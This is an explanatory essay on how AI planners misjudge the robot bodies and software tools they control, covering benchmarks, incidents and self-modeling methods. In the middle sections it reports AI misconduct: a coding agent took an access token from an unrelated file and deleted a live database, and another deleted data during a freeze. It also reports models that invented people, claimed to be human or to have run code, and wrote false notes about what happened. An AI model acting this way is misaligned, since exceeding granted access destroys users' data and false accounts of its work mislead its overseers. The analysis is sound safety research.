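The stairs were not one of the scored tasks. Sharrock and colleagues report the falls from testing without saying how many there were or which models were driving, so the evidence is anecdotal. Still, it distinguishes three causes.

At first the AI drove the robot down stairs as if it could walk. It began to avoid stairs after the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. This suggests the model could already predict what stairs do to wheeled machines but had been planning for the wrong body. The published prompt mentions the robot's tray and lack of arms but not its wheels, although one of the commands is called "drive."

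The model often couldn't tell stairs from ramps or other surfaces, and in those cases knowing that the robot had wheels did not help. A wheeled robot can use a ramp, so a planner that understood its body perfectly would also have approved the route.

In the third case, the model recognized the stairs and drove closer to take a picture so that it could warn people about them. It moved too far and went over the edge. Sharrock and colleagues attribute the fall to poor control of movement. But if embodiment includes the control system, the model was arguably wrong about its body here too. It accounted for having wheels but not for how imprecisely it could position them, or it would have taken the picture from farther away.

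The researchers conclude that nobody can list every physical constraint in a prompt for a more complex robot. Models sometimes violate even the constraints that are listed, as they did in ASIMOV-2.0.

### Four routes to harm

In the simplest case, the robot attempts an action it cannot do. Current models still make this mistake. *Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) tested 13 AI systems on 60 simulated robot tasks. In one variation, GPT-6.1-Sol could grasp an object just by naming it, as long as it had first brought the robot within reach. 30 of its 52 attempts were for objects out of reach. Grasping at empty air is usually harmless, but an impossible action becomes dangerous when the attempt has some other, harmful effect, as when a robot that cannot go down a step tries to and falls on a child below.

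A step can also succeed and do damage because the robot is heavier or stronger than a person. Suppose a kitchen drawer is stuck and the planner follows the usual advice to pull hard. The advice is safe for people partly because people are weak. If a person can pull with 250 newtons and the screws holding the cabinet to the wall fail at 500, the worst outcome is that the drawer stays shut. A robot that pulls with 900 newtons opens the drawer but also pulls the cabinet off the wall. The planner's estimate of P, the probability of success, was right, but its estimate of H, the expected harm, was far too low.

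On the third route, the robot lacks a sense that a person would use to notice that something had gone wrong. When Grok 4 delivered butter in one *Butter-Bench* run, it announced the delivery and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have replied. A person handing something over feels the weight leave their hand, but Sharrock and colleagues list no sensor on the robot that weighs the tray. They class the error as social, and the model could have asked, so the missing sense is only part of the explanation. Still, this was the only task that the human operators sometimes failed, and they also had no sense of touch, though Sharrock and colleagues suspect the messaging system caused those failures. Leaving too early with the butter only wastes a trip, but if someone had just started to lift a mug of hot tea from the tray, it could burn them.

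Finally, a robot can cause harm by wrongly declining a step that safety requires. Llama's refusal only left somebody without butter. In an invented version, oil is starting to smoke in a pan, and the two-armed robot with steel clamps could simply lift the pan off the flame. Its planner believes that hot handles need a cloth and sends it to look for one, and the oil catches fire. Refusing is the safer choice only if

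H(act) > H(do nothing)

If moving the pan has an expected harm of 0.3, and waiting carries a 5 percent chance of a fire with a harm score of 100, then waiting is worse because its expected harm is 5. A test that counts every refusal as safe would miss this.

### Twelve steps

Household tasks take many steps, and small error rates add up. If a plan has n steps and each has an independent probability p of being infeasible, the chance that at least one is infeasible is

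1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a planner includes a step the robot cannot do 3 percent of the time, and these errors are independent, the probability that a twelve-step plan contains at least one such step is 1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 0.31.

Independence is a poor assumption here, because one wrong belief can spoil many steps. Take the extreme case, in which 3 percent of plans rest on a mistaken belief that makes all twelve steps infeasible and the rest have no errors. The average error rate per step is still 3 percent, but the pattern is very different:

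| In 1,000 plans of twelve steps | Independent errors | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible steps | 360 | 360 |
| Plans with at least one | 306 | 30 |
| Plans with exactly one | 258 | 0 |
| Chance that a fresh attempt at a failed step is feasible | 97% | 0% |

So the 31 percent figure can overstate how many plans go wrong while badly understating how often a failure repeats. Real robots are somewhere in between. A planner that doesn't account for the robot's wheels will make mistakes only where the floor changes height. The robot might work for years in a single-level apartment but fall every day in the house next door, so an average failure rate across the two homes would not describe either one.

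A second model is also less useful for checking a plan if it shares the planner's wrong belief about the body. Suppose 3 percent of the planned steps are infeasible. A checker that independently misses one in ten of those would reduce the rate to 0.3 percent. But if the checker learned from the same human records and makes the same assumption about the body, it may miss nearly all of them.

Experiments by Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence that robots are stopped repeatedly in the same way. When a movement stopped early, for example because an arm had reached a joint's limit, they looked at the model's next three decisions. The same kind of stop occurred again in 57 percent of 6,241 such cases. Some of these repeats could be chance, because they don't report how often each kind of stop occurs overall. At least one command was also completed in 89 percent of the cases, so a robot that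 is moving again has not necessarily got past the obstacle.

### Stuck arms and occupied microwaves

Two recent benchmarks count unsafe or inapplicable actions in simulation. Many of the failures in them are unrelated to the robot's body. A simple test for whether the body matters to a failure is to ask whether a different body would have changed the right answer.

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested VLAs, in which any belief about the body is implicit in the movements. After training on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, the models had to complete tasks without breaking a safety rule, and any violation ended the attempt. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 performed best overall. The training data excluded the hardest level, shown in the last column.

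| Task (success rates for π0.5) | Basic | Varied | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object by a safe part | 79% | 59% | 35% |
| Interact with a simulated person | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| Reach around clutter on a table | 58% | 63% | 57% |
| Reach around an object in a person's hand | 55% | 59% | 51% |

On the hardest version of reaching around a hand-held object, π0.5 succeeded in 51 percent of attempts, collided in 10 percent, and failed without a collision in the other 39 percent. Cui and colleagues found that the arm often hesitated, swung back and forth until time ran out, or moved into a position where its joints could not turn far enough to continue. The joint-limit failures clearly concern the body, since an arm with a wider range of motion could have carried on. The hesitation has more to do with how the arm was controlled than with its physical limits. It is unclear whether the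 collisions concern the body, because the model may have had the wrong position for either the obstacle or the arm's elbow.

Other failures did not depend on the robot's body. Models made a stable, collision-free grasp on the wrong bowl because it looked like the right one. In a separate test, the errors were mostly failures to recognize danger. Two models that reason about scenes but don't move a robot received dangerous instructions that they should have refused. RoboBrain 2.0 refused 80 percent of the openly malicious instructions but only 20 percent of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain refused 56 and 36 percent, respectively.

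*ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynAfford, which is about objects that are temporarily unusable. A robot has to put a mug in a microwave that is already running, or a dirty cloth in a drawer. None of these obstacles depends on the robot's body, since a running microwave is unavailable to everybody. Chen and colleagues leave geometric limits for later work.

CAPEAM, the best existing system the researchers tested, still completed only 9 percent of tasks in familiar rooms and 19 percent in new ones. It probably did better in new rooms because only half of the tasks there involved an unusable object, compared with 80 percent in familiar rooms. SayCan, the system with the feasibility score, completed less than 1 percent in either, although the researchers told it which objects were visible. A score for whether a skill will work helps little if it doesn't account for the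 state of the object.

Chen and colleagues added a module, ADAPT, that checks whether an object is usable and, if not, waits or fixes the problem. It raised CAPEAM's overall success rates by less than two percentage points. In a separate comparison on tasks with unusable objects, success rose from 6 to 28 percent, and a rule-based version that was given the true state of every object reached 46 percent. (That comparison must have used a small subset, since a gain that large on all such tasks would have raised the overall rates much further.) Much of the difficulty was therefore in recognizing an object's state from a camera image.

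DynAfford shows how a plan can fail after one wrong assumption. In one task, CAPEAM had to microwave an egg and put it on the countertop. The microwave was unavailable, and the system kept repeating actions that couldn't work until it failed after 797 steps. With ADAPT, it waited and finished in 206. DynAfford also describes cascading failures, in which an early unmet condition makes later steps fail too. A planner that is wrong about its body could easily repeat impossible actions in the same way, but ADAPT's solution would not carry over. Waiting worked because the microwave eventually became free, but waiting at the top of a step won't help a wheeled robot get down.

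### Kicks, claims and findings

*Butter-Bench* gives a first-hand account of a real robot's stair falls, which happened because a model planned for the wrong body. Sharrock and colleagues mention no injuries. Other robots have hurt people, but the causes were different or are unknown.

In June 2026, news outlets reported that a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot, had kicked a small boy in the stomach during a public show in Xinjiang. The boy doubled over and fell but was not seriously injured, according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026), which gives the robot's weight as about 70 pounds (32 kilograms). A Polish report, *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026), also describes the kick as accidental. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) adds that the boy had leaned in close during a spinning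 kick, and that a G1 had injured another child in March by swinging its arm during a dance routine.

Lim explains that people program the moves for such shows in advance, and that these robots are still poor at detecting and avoiding sudden changes around them. The three reports contain no evidence that a planner misjudged what the body could do. The injury resembles the second and third routes because a strong body completed its movement and apparently did not detect the child in the way, but people decided to run a kicking routine within reach of a crowd.

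Official findings exist for older machines. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot* summarizes a case from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. In June 2017, a worker entered a robot's enclosure to adjust guide rails. The robot started its next cycle and pinned the worker against a conveyor, puncturing the worker's chest. The robot was a fixed industrial machine, and there is no sign that it had an AI planner capable of holding beliefs.

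The most serious claims about humanoids are allegations. Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the American company Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. The suit also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, according to VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired*, which cites CNBC. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and will discredit the claims in court. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports that no trial had tested the claims as of early December 2026.

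Even if the account of the refrigerator is accurate, the gash in the door could have come from a malfunction, such as a motor fault or a software bug, or from a bad plan based on the strength of a human arm. To tell which, an investigator would need the planner's text, the commands it sent and the sensor readings from the seconds before the damage.

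## Do software agents misjudge themselves in the same way?

A language model can also act without a robot, as a *software agent* that runs commands, edits files, searches the web and sends messages. Its closest equivalent to a body is its tools, permissions, speed and memory, which differ from a person's at least as much as wheels differ from legs. An agent can change thousands of files in seconds and run thousands of copies at once, but it may keep no memory between sessions and cannot move physical objects.

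Software agents sometimes claim physical abilities they lack, and they often overestimate how long their work will take. Human-derived priors may cause these errors, but this is much less certain than in the case of a robot that drives down the stairs as if it could walk.

### A blazer and a laptop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind *Butter-Bench*, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and wrote to customers on Slack. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, the prompt told the model that it was "a digital agent" and that people at Andon Labs could do physical work for it.

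On March 31, the model referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also wrote that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything, and it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then described in its notes an invented meeting at which security explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. After that, it stopped claiming to be a person.

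The model overestimated its abilities when it promised a delivery, since it could not make one. Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode. The prompt may have contributed, because it also called the model the owner of a vending machine and gave it a name, an email address and a home office. Such details are much more common in records about people than in records about software, so by the averaging formula they would shift the model's predictions toward a human shopkeeper. The model's own sentence about signing a contract in person would then shift them further. This explanation fits the order of events, but nobody has tested it.

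OpenAI's o3 made a similar claim. The AI research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version in April 2025, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) recounts that o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. The model also described mistakes in using this imaginary computer, such as miscopying a number because the line had wrapped on the screen.

Marks and colleagues offer one explanation for both cases. A model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, most of them human, and later training selects and refines one of these, the assistant. The model still draws on human characters when it writes the assistant's lines, so the assistant sometimes claims to have a laptop or a tie. The effect can also be harmless, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked why humans crave sugar and wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies." Marks and colleagues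 are unsure how much of a model's behavior this explains.

Training may instead have rewarded answers that looked well checked, including those that claimed the code had been run. In that case, the claim about the laptop would be a false excuse and would not be evidence of what the model expects it can do. Models also invent things that have nothing to do with bodies. The shopkeeping model for a time told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist, and "Sarah" may have been the same kind of invention.

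### How long the work takes

Estimates of working time provide better evidence because researchers can check them against a clock. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. But two small open models usually underestimated their times, with median ratios of 0.55 and 0.78. All four models were presumably trained mostly on human text, so learning from people does not by itself make a model's estimates too long.

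Garikaparthi describes the long estimates as human-scale, but for the harder tasks they were probably much shorter than the time a person would need. The slowest responses took about 90 seconds, and six times that is nine minutes. Few programmers could write a program that searches text for patterns, one of the hardest tasks, in that time.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents on 222 tasks, some of which take hours. Each agent predicted how long it would take to do a task, and did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

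| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too long | Average ratio of forecast to actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | About 3 |

The average ratio is a geometric mean, so a forecast that is twice as long as it should be and one that is half as long cancel out. Forecasts for individual tasks were less accurate than these averages suggest. Even Fable's were typically too long or too short by a factor of 2.6.

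People tend to make the opposite error and underestimate how long their own tasks will take. So the agents don't reproduce the human forecasting bias, but their estimates could still reflect how long such work takes people.

In an earlier, more direct test, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran 4,100 sessions with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, varying whether the question was about the model itself, a frontier AI agent or a skilled human professional. Fable's time estimates for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Small wording changes moved the estimates by only about 10 percent. For rewriting LuaJIT, which runs programs in the Lua language, Fable predicted 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person. Both models also expected people to beat AI agents at operating a desktop computer.

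So the models' forecasts were not simply human working times. The models may have started from a human time and shortened it too little. That would fit the results for short tasks, where the models predicted they would be no faster than a person and their forecasts were further above the real times than on long tasks.

Agents can also misjudge themselves because they lack information. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished task had taken. Agents with a tool that showed the elapsed time answered almost perfectly. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to rely on the session record, which is full of timestamps, its typical error was only a factor of 1.07. Once the researchers removed these and other time cues, the error grew to a factor of 5.4, even though the model's priors had not changed.

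Agents also misjudge how much text they will process. Models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and providers charge by the token. Bai, Huang and colleagues (*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, 2026) had models predict their token use before starting coding tasks, and all of them underestimated it. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of how agents estimate their remaining budgets, found that agents underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it.

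Errors in an agent's estimates of its own token use are hard to explain by copying, since people don't use tokens and so provide no figures to copy. Most of an agent's cost comes from feeding the whole history back into the model at every step. A sense of effort learned from people might leave this cost out, because a person doesn't reread all their notes before each keystroke. But it is just as possible that the model lacks the information it needs to estimate the cost.

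Even an accurate estimate of how long a task would take a human would be a poor guide to an agent's token use. Bai and colleagues compared agents' token use with experts' estimates of how long each task would take a programmer. About 7 percent of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

### Time to notice a mistake

A human sense of scale could also mislead an agent about safety. Much everyday advice about computer work assumes that somebody can stop a mistake partway. "Start it, watch what happens and stop if it looks wrong" is reasonable for a person who is renaming files by hand. The damage is roughly

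files changed wrongly = (changes per second) × (seconds until somebody stops it)

Like the robot that pulls hard on a stuck drawer, a software agent could be right that an action will succeed and still greatly underestimate the expected harm. Suppose a person renames one file every five seconds and notices an error after a minute, when 12 files have the wrong name. An agent that renames 500 files a second would get 30,000 wrong in the same minute, and somebody would have to stop it within 24 milliseconds to limit the damage to 12. Ten copies of the agent with the same mistaken instruction could misname 300,000.

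Differences in access and memory could make this worse. A person who lacks a password usually has to ask a colleague, who may object to the plan, but an agent that finds the password in a file skips that conversation. An agent may also start a new session with no record of having wiped the wrong folder, a mistake a person would probably remember for years.

However, people have also spent decades running commands that change thousands of files, and they have written a great deal about the resulting disasters. They advise making a backup, trying the command on a copy and previewing the changes. A model trained on this material should have learned to be careful with bulk changes. The argument therefore works only if the model plans as if it were a person working by hand. Measured errors in time estimates provide little support for that. Recent agents overestimated how long tasks would take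 by an average factor of 1.3 to 3, whereas the agent in the example is 2,500 times as fast as the person. But those estimates were for whole tasks, and an agent might judge a single command differently.

### Two deleted databases

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a practice environment when a login credential didn't match. It looked for a fix without asking for help and found an access token (a kind of password for programs) in an unrelated file. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent then deleted the database and its backups with a single request, and the company had a 30-hour outage.

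Nobody could have intervened within nine seconds, so the incident supports the claim that speed removes a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the agent expected to have as much time as a person would to notice a mistake. The damage also came from a single request, which would have done as much harm if a person had sent it. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* points to the hosting company's system as another cause, because it carried out destructive requests without asking for confirmation. The published accounts rely heavily on the founder, Jer Crane, who had an obvious interest in how people assigned the blame.

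An earlier case looks more like a failure to follow instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the agent, said it had wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. A human employee would also have been wrong to delete the database, at any speed. Neither case is good evidence for a human-derived error about scale.

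### Telling the causes apart

For time estimates, the best test would use tasks on which people's speed and the agent's speed differ by varying amounts. Researchers would time both and fit

log F = a + b log M + c log W

where F is the agent's forecast, M is the time the agent really takes and W is the time skilled people take. Suppose that two tasks each take the agent five minutes, but one takes people 20 minutes and the other takes them 10 hours. If c is close to zero, the agent gives both tasks similar forecasts. If c is clearly positive, it gives a longer forecast for the task that takes people longer, as a human-derived prior would predict. *AgentTime* measured M, but for human times it has only the models' guesses.

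Researchers could then change the agent's speed, since Garikaparthi notes that some companies sell the same model at several speeds. If telling the agent its speed corrects the forecasts, the error came at least partly from missing information. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that doesn't know its own speed has to base its estimate on something, and human working times are an obvious candidate.

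Testing claims about laptops and blazers requires a different experiment. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern of internal activity in three open models that tracks how closely each one is acting as its default assistant. The models usually still described themselves as AI when told to play a role such as a lawyer, but they were more likely to take on the role completely when the researchers shifted this activity away from the assistant.

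One could run a simulated shop hundreds of times with such a model, steering it toward or away from the assistant persona and varying whether the prompt calls it the owner or shop software. The useful comparison is between false promises to deliver in person and invented payment accounts.

| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Role-play | Promises to deliver in person change with the push and the prompt, while invented accounts stay about as common |
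| Ordinary fabrication | Both kinds are common whenever the model lacks a fact, whatever its role |
| Missing information | Promises stop when the prompt lists exactly what the model can and cannot do |
| Reward for looking competent | False claims are most common where they make the work look better |

The experiment should also record what the model does. In *Project Vend*, physical help cost money by the hour. If a model promises to deliver a parcel but still books a person to carry it, its false belief affects only what it says. If it cancels the booking because it expects to carry the parcel itself, it has made the same kind of planning error as the robot on the stairs.

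## How can a machine represent what its own body can do?

The towel robot fell down the step because its planner assumed that it had legs, and nothing in the system represented its actual body. A capability self-model should fill that gap by estimating P, the probability of success, for the robot's own body. Engineers have tried four approaches: having the robot learn a model of its shape and motion by moving, giving its planner a written description of its body, training the system to estimate whether each skill will work, and asking the language model how likely the robot is to succeed.

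### Learning a body by moving it

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape. It had eight motorized joints, a sensor for each joint's angle and two sensors for the tilt of its main body, but no drawing of how its parts fitted together. It repeated a cycle of three steps:

1. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted.
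2. A program searched for body shapes that would explain all the tilts so far, and produced 15 candidates.
3. The program searched for a new movement on which the candidates' predictions disagreed most, and the robot made that movement next.

Disagreement helps because it lets a test separate the candidates. Suppose one candidate has a hind leg of 10 centimeters and another has one of 5. If the robot lifts that leg, both candidates predict about the same tilt, so the result can't separate them. If the robot pushes down with the leg, one predicts a tilt of 12 degrees and the other 5, so the sensor reading is evidence against one of them.

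After 16 movements, the program used the most accurate candidate to design a way of walking in simulation, which the robot then tried on the floor. The final model had the right arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 of 30 for two versions that moved at random. The method was still wrong in most runs, but errors tended to be larger when the candidates disagreed more, so the robot could use disagreement as a clue that its model was wrong.

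The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg and ran the cycle again. The damaged leg was 9.7 centimeters long, and estimates of its length were off by 2.2 centimeters on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 for the random versions. With a corrected model, the robot found a different gait and moved forward again.

Later robots learned their shape from cameras. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, reached an accuracy of about one percent of the robot's workspace, but their setup needed five depth cameras. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, managed with one ordinary camera and an arm with four joints. Their model is a function of a point in space, x, and the joint angles, q:

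f(x, q) ≈ 1 if the body fills point x when its joints are at q, and 0 if it doesn't

The camera filmed the arm in thousands of poses, and software cut out its silhouette in each image. Training adjusted f until the silhouettes it predicted matched the filmed ones. To reach a target, the robot searches for joint angles that put its hand there. To avoid an obstacle, it rejects any angles for which f is 1 at a point inside the obstacle.

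Hu and Lipson's group also replaced one link of the arm with a bent one. The predicted silhouettes stopped matching the camera images, and a robot could use such a mismatch to detect damage. Retraining on new images made them match again. But the group had painted the arm black and blue and filmed it against a plain background. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tested the same method in cluttered, noisy scenes and had to add software to clean up the images and separate the robot from its surroundings. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) used a camera mounted on a legged robot instead of an outside camera. After the researchers fitted a damaged hind leg, the robot's motion no longer matched the model's predictions. Once they retrained the model, the robot walked forward again.

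The method now works on much more complex bodies. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a humanoid with 29 joints. It first learned to pick out its own silhouette when a person or an identical robot was also in view, and then learned its shape from those silhouettes. In 44 of 50 attempts to reach a small lamp, its hand came within 10 centimeters, a generous threshold for success given that the hand was 14 centimeters long. In a harder test, the robot had to put its arm through a round hole in a board, and it reached the lamp behind the board in 10 of 14 attempts.

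This humanoid needed external support when it copied a person's whole-body movements, because the learned model covers only the space that the body fills, not gravity or contact. In the kitchen, a shape model could predict whether the two-armed robot's clamps would fit around the 25-kilogram box, but not whether lifting the box would tip the base. It also couldn't distinguish a hot pan from a cold one, since both fill the same space. Bongard's robot was a partial exception, since its candidate models were physical simulations that had to predict how the body would tilt.

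### A file about the robot

Language models work with text, so an obvious alternative is to describe the body in text. Most modern robots already come with a file in a format called URDF, which lists parts, joints and ranges of motion. *Extracting Semantics* (2026) points out that the format has no standard way to record what those parts mean. A file might list two sliding joints with a range of 4 centimeters each, without recording that together they form a gripper able to hold a drink can.

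Several recent projects give software an explicit description of what a robot can do. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes an "Embodiment Profile", a short document that the software loads for whichever robot it is running. *Embodied RAG++* (2026) draws facts from product manuals and stores them on "capability cards". If somebody asks the system to heat a 27-liter food container to 240 degrees, it looks up the relevant capabilities and applies fixed rules to decide which object and which robot can do the job. A language model helps read the manuals but doesn't make the final decision.

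*iAm.md* (Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent itself writes the description of the robot. The agent reads the robot's URDF and configuration files, inspects the software connections on the running robot, and produces a plain text file called iAm.md, with fixed headings for the robot's identity, physical structure, motors, sensors, software functions and remaining unknowns.

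The agent has to write "unknown" when it can't establish a value. Otherwise, a language model would tend to fill in a plausible value, which may be based on human bodies. The file also distinguishes between the robot accepting a command and the command having its physical effect. For example, the test robot's gripper reports success when its fingers get close enough to the commanded position. No sensor can confirm that the fingers are still holding anything, so the file lists that as unknown. This gives a planner a reason to check the camera before the robot drives away, in case the gripper is empty.

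Guarino and colleagues compared a coding agent that had the file with one that didn't. Both ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and had 110 minutes to write a program that would make a simulated TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm, pick up a drink can and put it on a sofa.

| | With the file | Without the file |
|---|---|---|
| Program that passed the final check | After 50.4 minutes | None in 110 minutes |
| First verified approach to the can | After 7.8 minutes | After 26.4 minutes |
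| Successful grasps | 4 of 10 | 0 of 19 |
| Calls to the model | 103 | 186 |

The agent without the file had to work out the gripper's limits by trial and error. In its first attempts, it made 13 requests for positions that the software couldn't convert into joint angles.

The comparison used one simulated robot with a single run per condition, so some of the gap could be luck. It suggests that a description helps an agent use a body's abilities. Because the task was possible for the robot, the comparison doesn't show that an agent with a description would turn down an impossible one. Guarino and colleagues leave other robot bodies and an independent safety check on each movement to future work.

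A file also can't list what changes from minute to minute. Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Body*, give the example of a robot writing with a pen. The robot receives commands for the position of its gripper, but the writing happens at the tip of the pen. If the tip is 12 centimeters below the gripper, the gripper has to stop 12 centimeters above the paper. If the robot then picks the pen up again 2 centimeters lower down, the tip is only 10 centimeters below the gripper and the old command leaves it hanging in the air. (The distances are invented.)

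KnowBody therefore keeps the permanent shape of the fingers separate from the temporary position of the tool. It builds a description of the body from a recording of one unrelated movement, supplemented by hardware data and measurements. A vision-language model can query this description before acting, and the system returns "unknown" for anything outside the range that the evidence supports. In 32 trials of four tasks on a real arm, the model completed 75 percent with KnowBody and 25 percent in a standard coding-agent setup. The tasks were short, such as pushing an apple and pouring, but both setups used the same model, so the improvement must have come from what the model could find out about the body or from how the system presented it.

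### Multiplying by the chance of success

The most direct way to estimate P is to let the robot try each of its skills many times. SayCan, the system whose two-part score could lead the towel robot to ask for help, gets the second part of its score this way. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan et al., 2022) describes how the system obtains both parts.

The language model estimates how well each skill on a fixed list fits the instruction by rating the skill's name as the next line of the plan, rather than writing a plan freely. A network trained by reinforcement learning estimates the chance that the skill will succeed. Each attempt at a skill earns a reward of 1 if the robot carries out the command and 0 if it doesn't, and the network learns to predict this reward from the camera image and the skill's name.

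Ahn and colleagues' robot had only one arm. Suppose that it has just taken a bag of chips out of a drawer, and that the instruction was to bring the chips and close the drawer. A person would close the drawer with the other hand. With invented figures, the scores might be:

| Next step | Fit with the instruction | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the drawer | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
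| Put the chips on the counter | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Bring the chips to the person | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

Closing the drawer is the most sensible step for somebody with two hands, but the robot doesn't choose it because its only gripper is holding the chips. Instead, it puts the chips on the counter, closes the drawer and picks them up again, as the real robot did.

On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, the system chose a correct plan 84 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent without the success estimates. The estimates helped most on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, raising the number of correct plans from two to seven. Carrying out the plans was harder, and the robot completed 74 percent of the instructions in the mock kitchen and 60 percent in a real one.

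The score omits H, the expected harm. It treats a failed step as making no progress, so dropping a glass on somebody's foot counts the same as closing the gripper on empty air. Harmful successes are worse because they raise the estimate. For example, if the clamp robot hands over a hot pan and the person takes it, the attempt scores 1.

SayCan also has no success estimate for anything outside its list of skills. If asked to fold laundry, it can only choose among the skills it has or stop. Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills by extending the list, with a success estimate for each and an example in the prompt. The system planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but completed only 33 percent of them. They also report that the system reacts poorly when a skill fails despite a high estimate.

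*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen et al., 2022) addressed that last problem. People wrote down the conditions that each skill needs, such as a free hand, and a program compared them with the current situation. If a condition wasn't met, the program reported the failed step to the language model, sometimes with the reason, and prompted it for a correction. On a four-legged Spot robot with a single arm, this let the planner fix a step that would have needed a second arm.

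Raman and colleagues also ran 100 household tasks in seven simulated homes. Human judges rated 49.6 percent of the best version's plans as correct, against 28.9 percent for a version of SayCan. The SayCan version had perfect information about which steps were possible, and every step it chose could be carried out, but apparently those steps often didn't accomplish the task.

Explaining failures probably helped less than the gap suggests. Telling the model only that the task had failed produced 41.1 percent correct plans, and adding the exact reason raised this to 42.6 percent. A better way of matching the model's words to the robot's skills accounted for most of the rest. SayCan may also have been at a disadvantage, since it could score at most 1,500 of more than 50,000 possible actions at each step.

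Knowing which actions are possible matters a great deal, even for a machine that can predict their results perfectly. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* describes a block-stacking planner that made perfect predictions because it used the simulator itself. When the researchers gave it wrong information about which actions were possible and little time to search, its plans failed catastrophically.

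### Graying out what the arm can't reach

A machine can calculate some of its body's limits from geometry instead of learning them by trial and error. In *PhysVLM*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2025) map everywhere a robot arm can reach. A program samples joint angles within their limits, calculates where each set would put the end of the arm, and marks the small cube of space containing that point as reachable. As the robot works, its depth camera measures the position of each visible surface, and the program looks up the matching cube. It then grays out the unreachable parts of the depth image and gives the result to a vision-language model along with the ordinary photo.

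The model doesn't have to interpret joint limits or arm lengths, so the gray areas work for any arm. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, PhysVLM, to use these maps and compared it with general models on planning tasks. If an object was out of reach, a correct plan had to move the robot closer first.

| | Everything within reach | Some objects out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| PhysVLM | 69.2% | 48.4% |
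| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 35.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 73.6% | 32.1% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are old models, and newer ones may lose less when objects are out of reach. The map also helped without special training. When GPT-4o answered questions about two arms that PhysVLM had never trained on, adding the map raised its score from 56.7 to 66.6 on one and from 61.5 to 68.1 on the other. (These are averaged grades, not percentages of correct answers.)

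Reach is only one part of P. The map shows where the end of the arm can be, but not whether the arm can approach from a useful angle or get there without its elbow hitting a cupboard. KnowBody checks the route separately, because an arm may be able to hold a position it cannot move to smoothly. Neither calculation includes grip strength or the object's weight.

### Asking the model

The self-model that takes the least effort to build is a language model prompted to estimate the probability that the robot will succeed at a task, such as picking up a glass. It can produce an estimate for any task without using any robot time.

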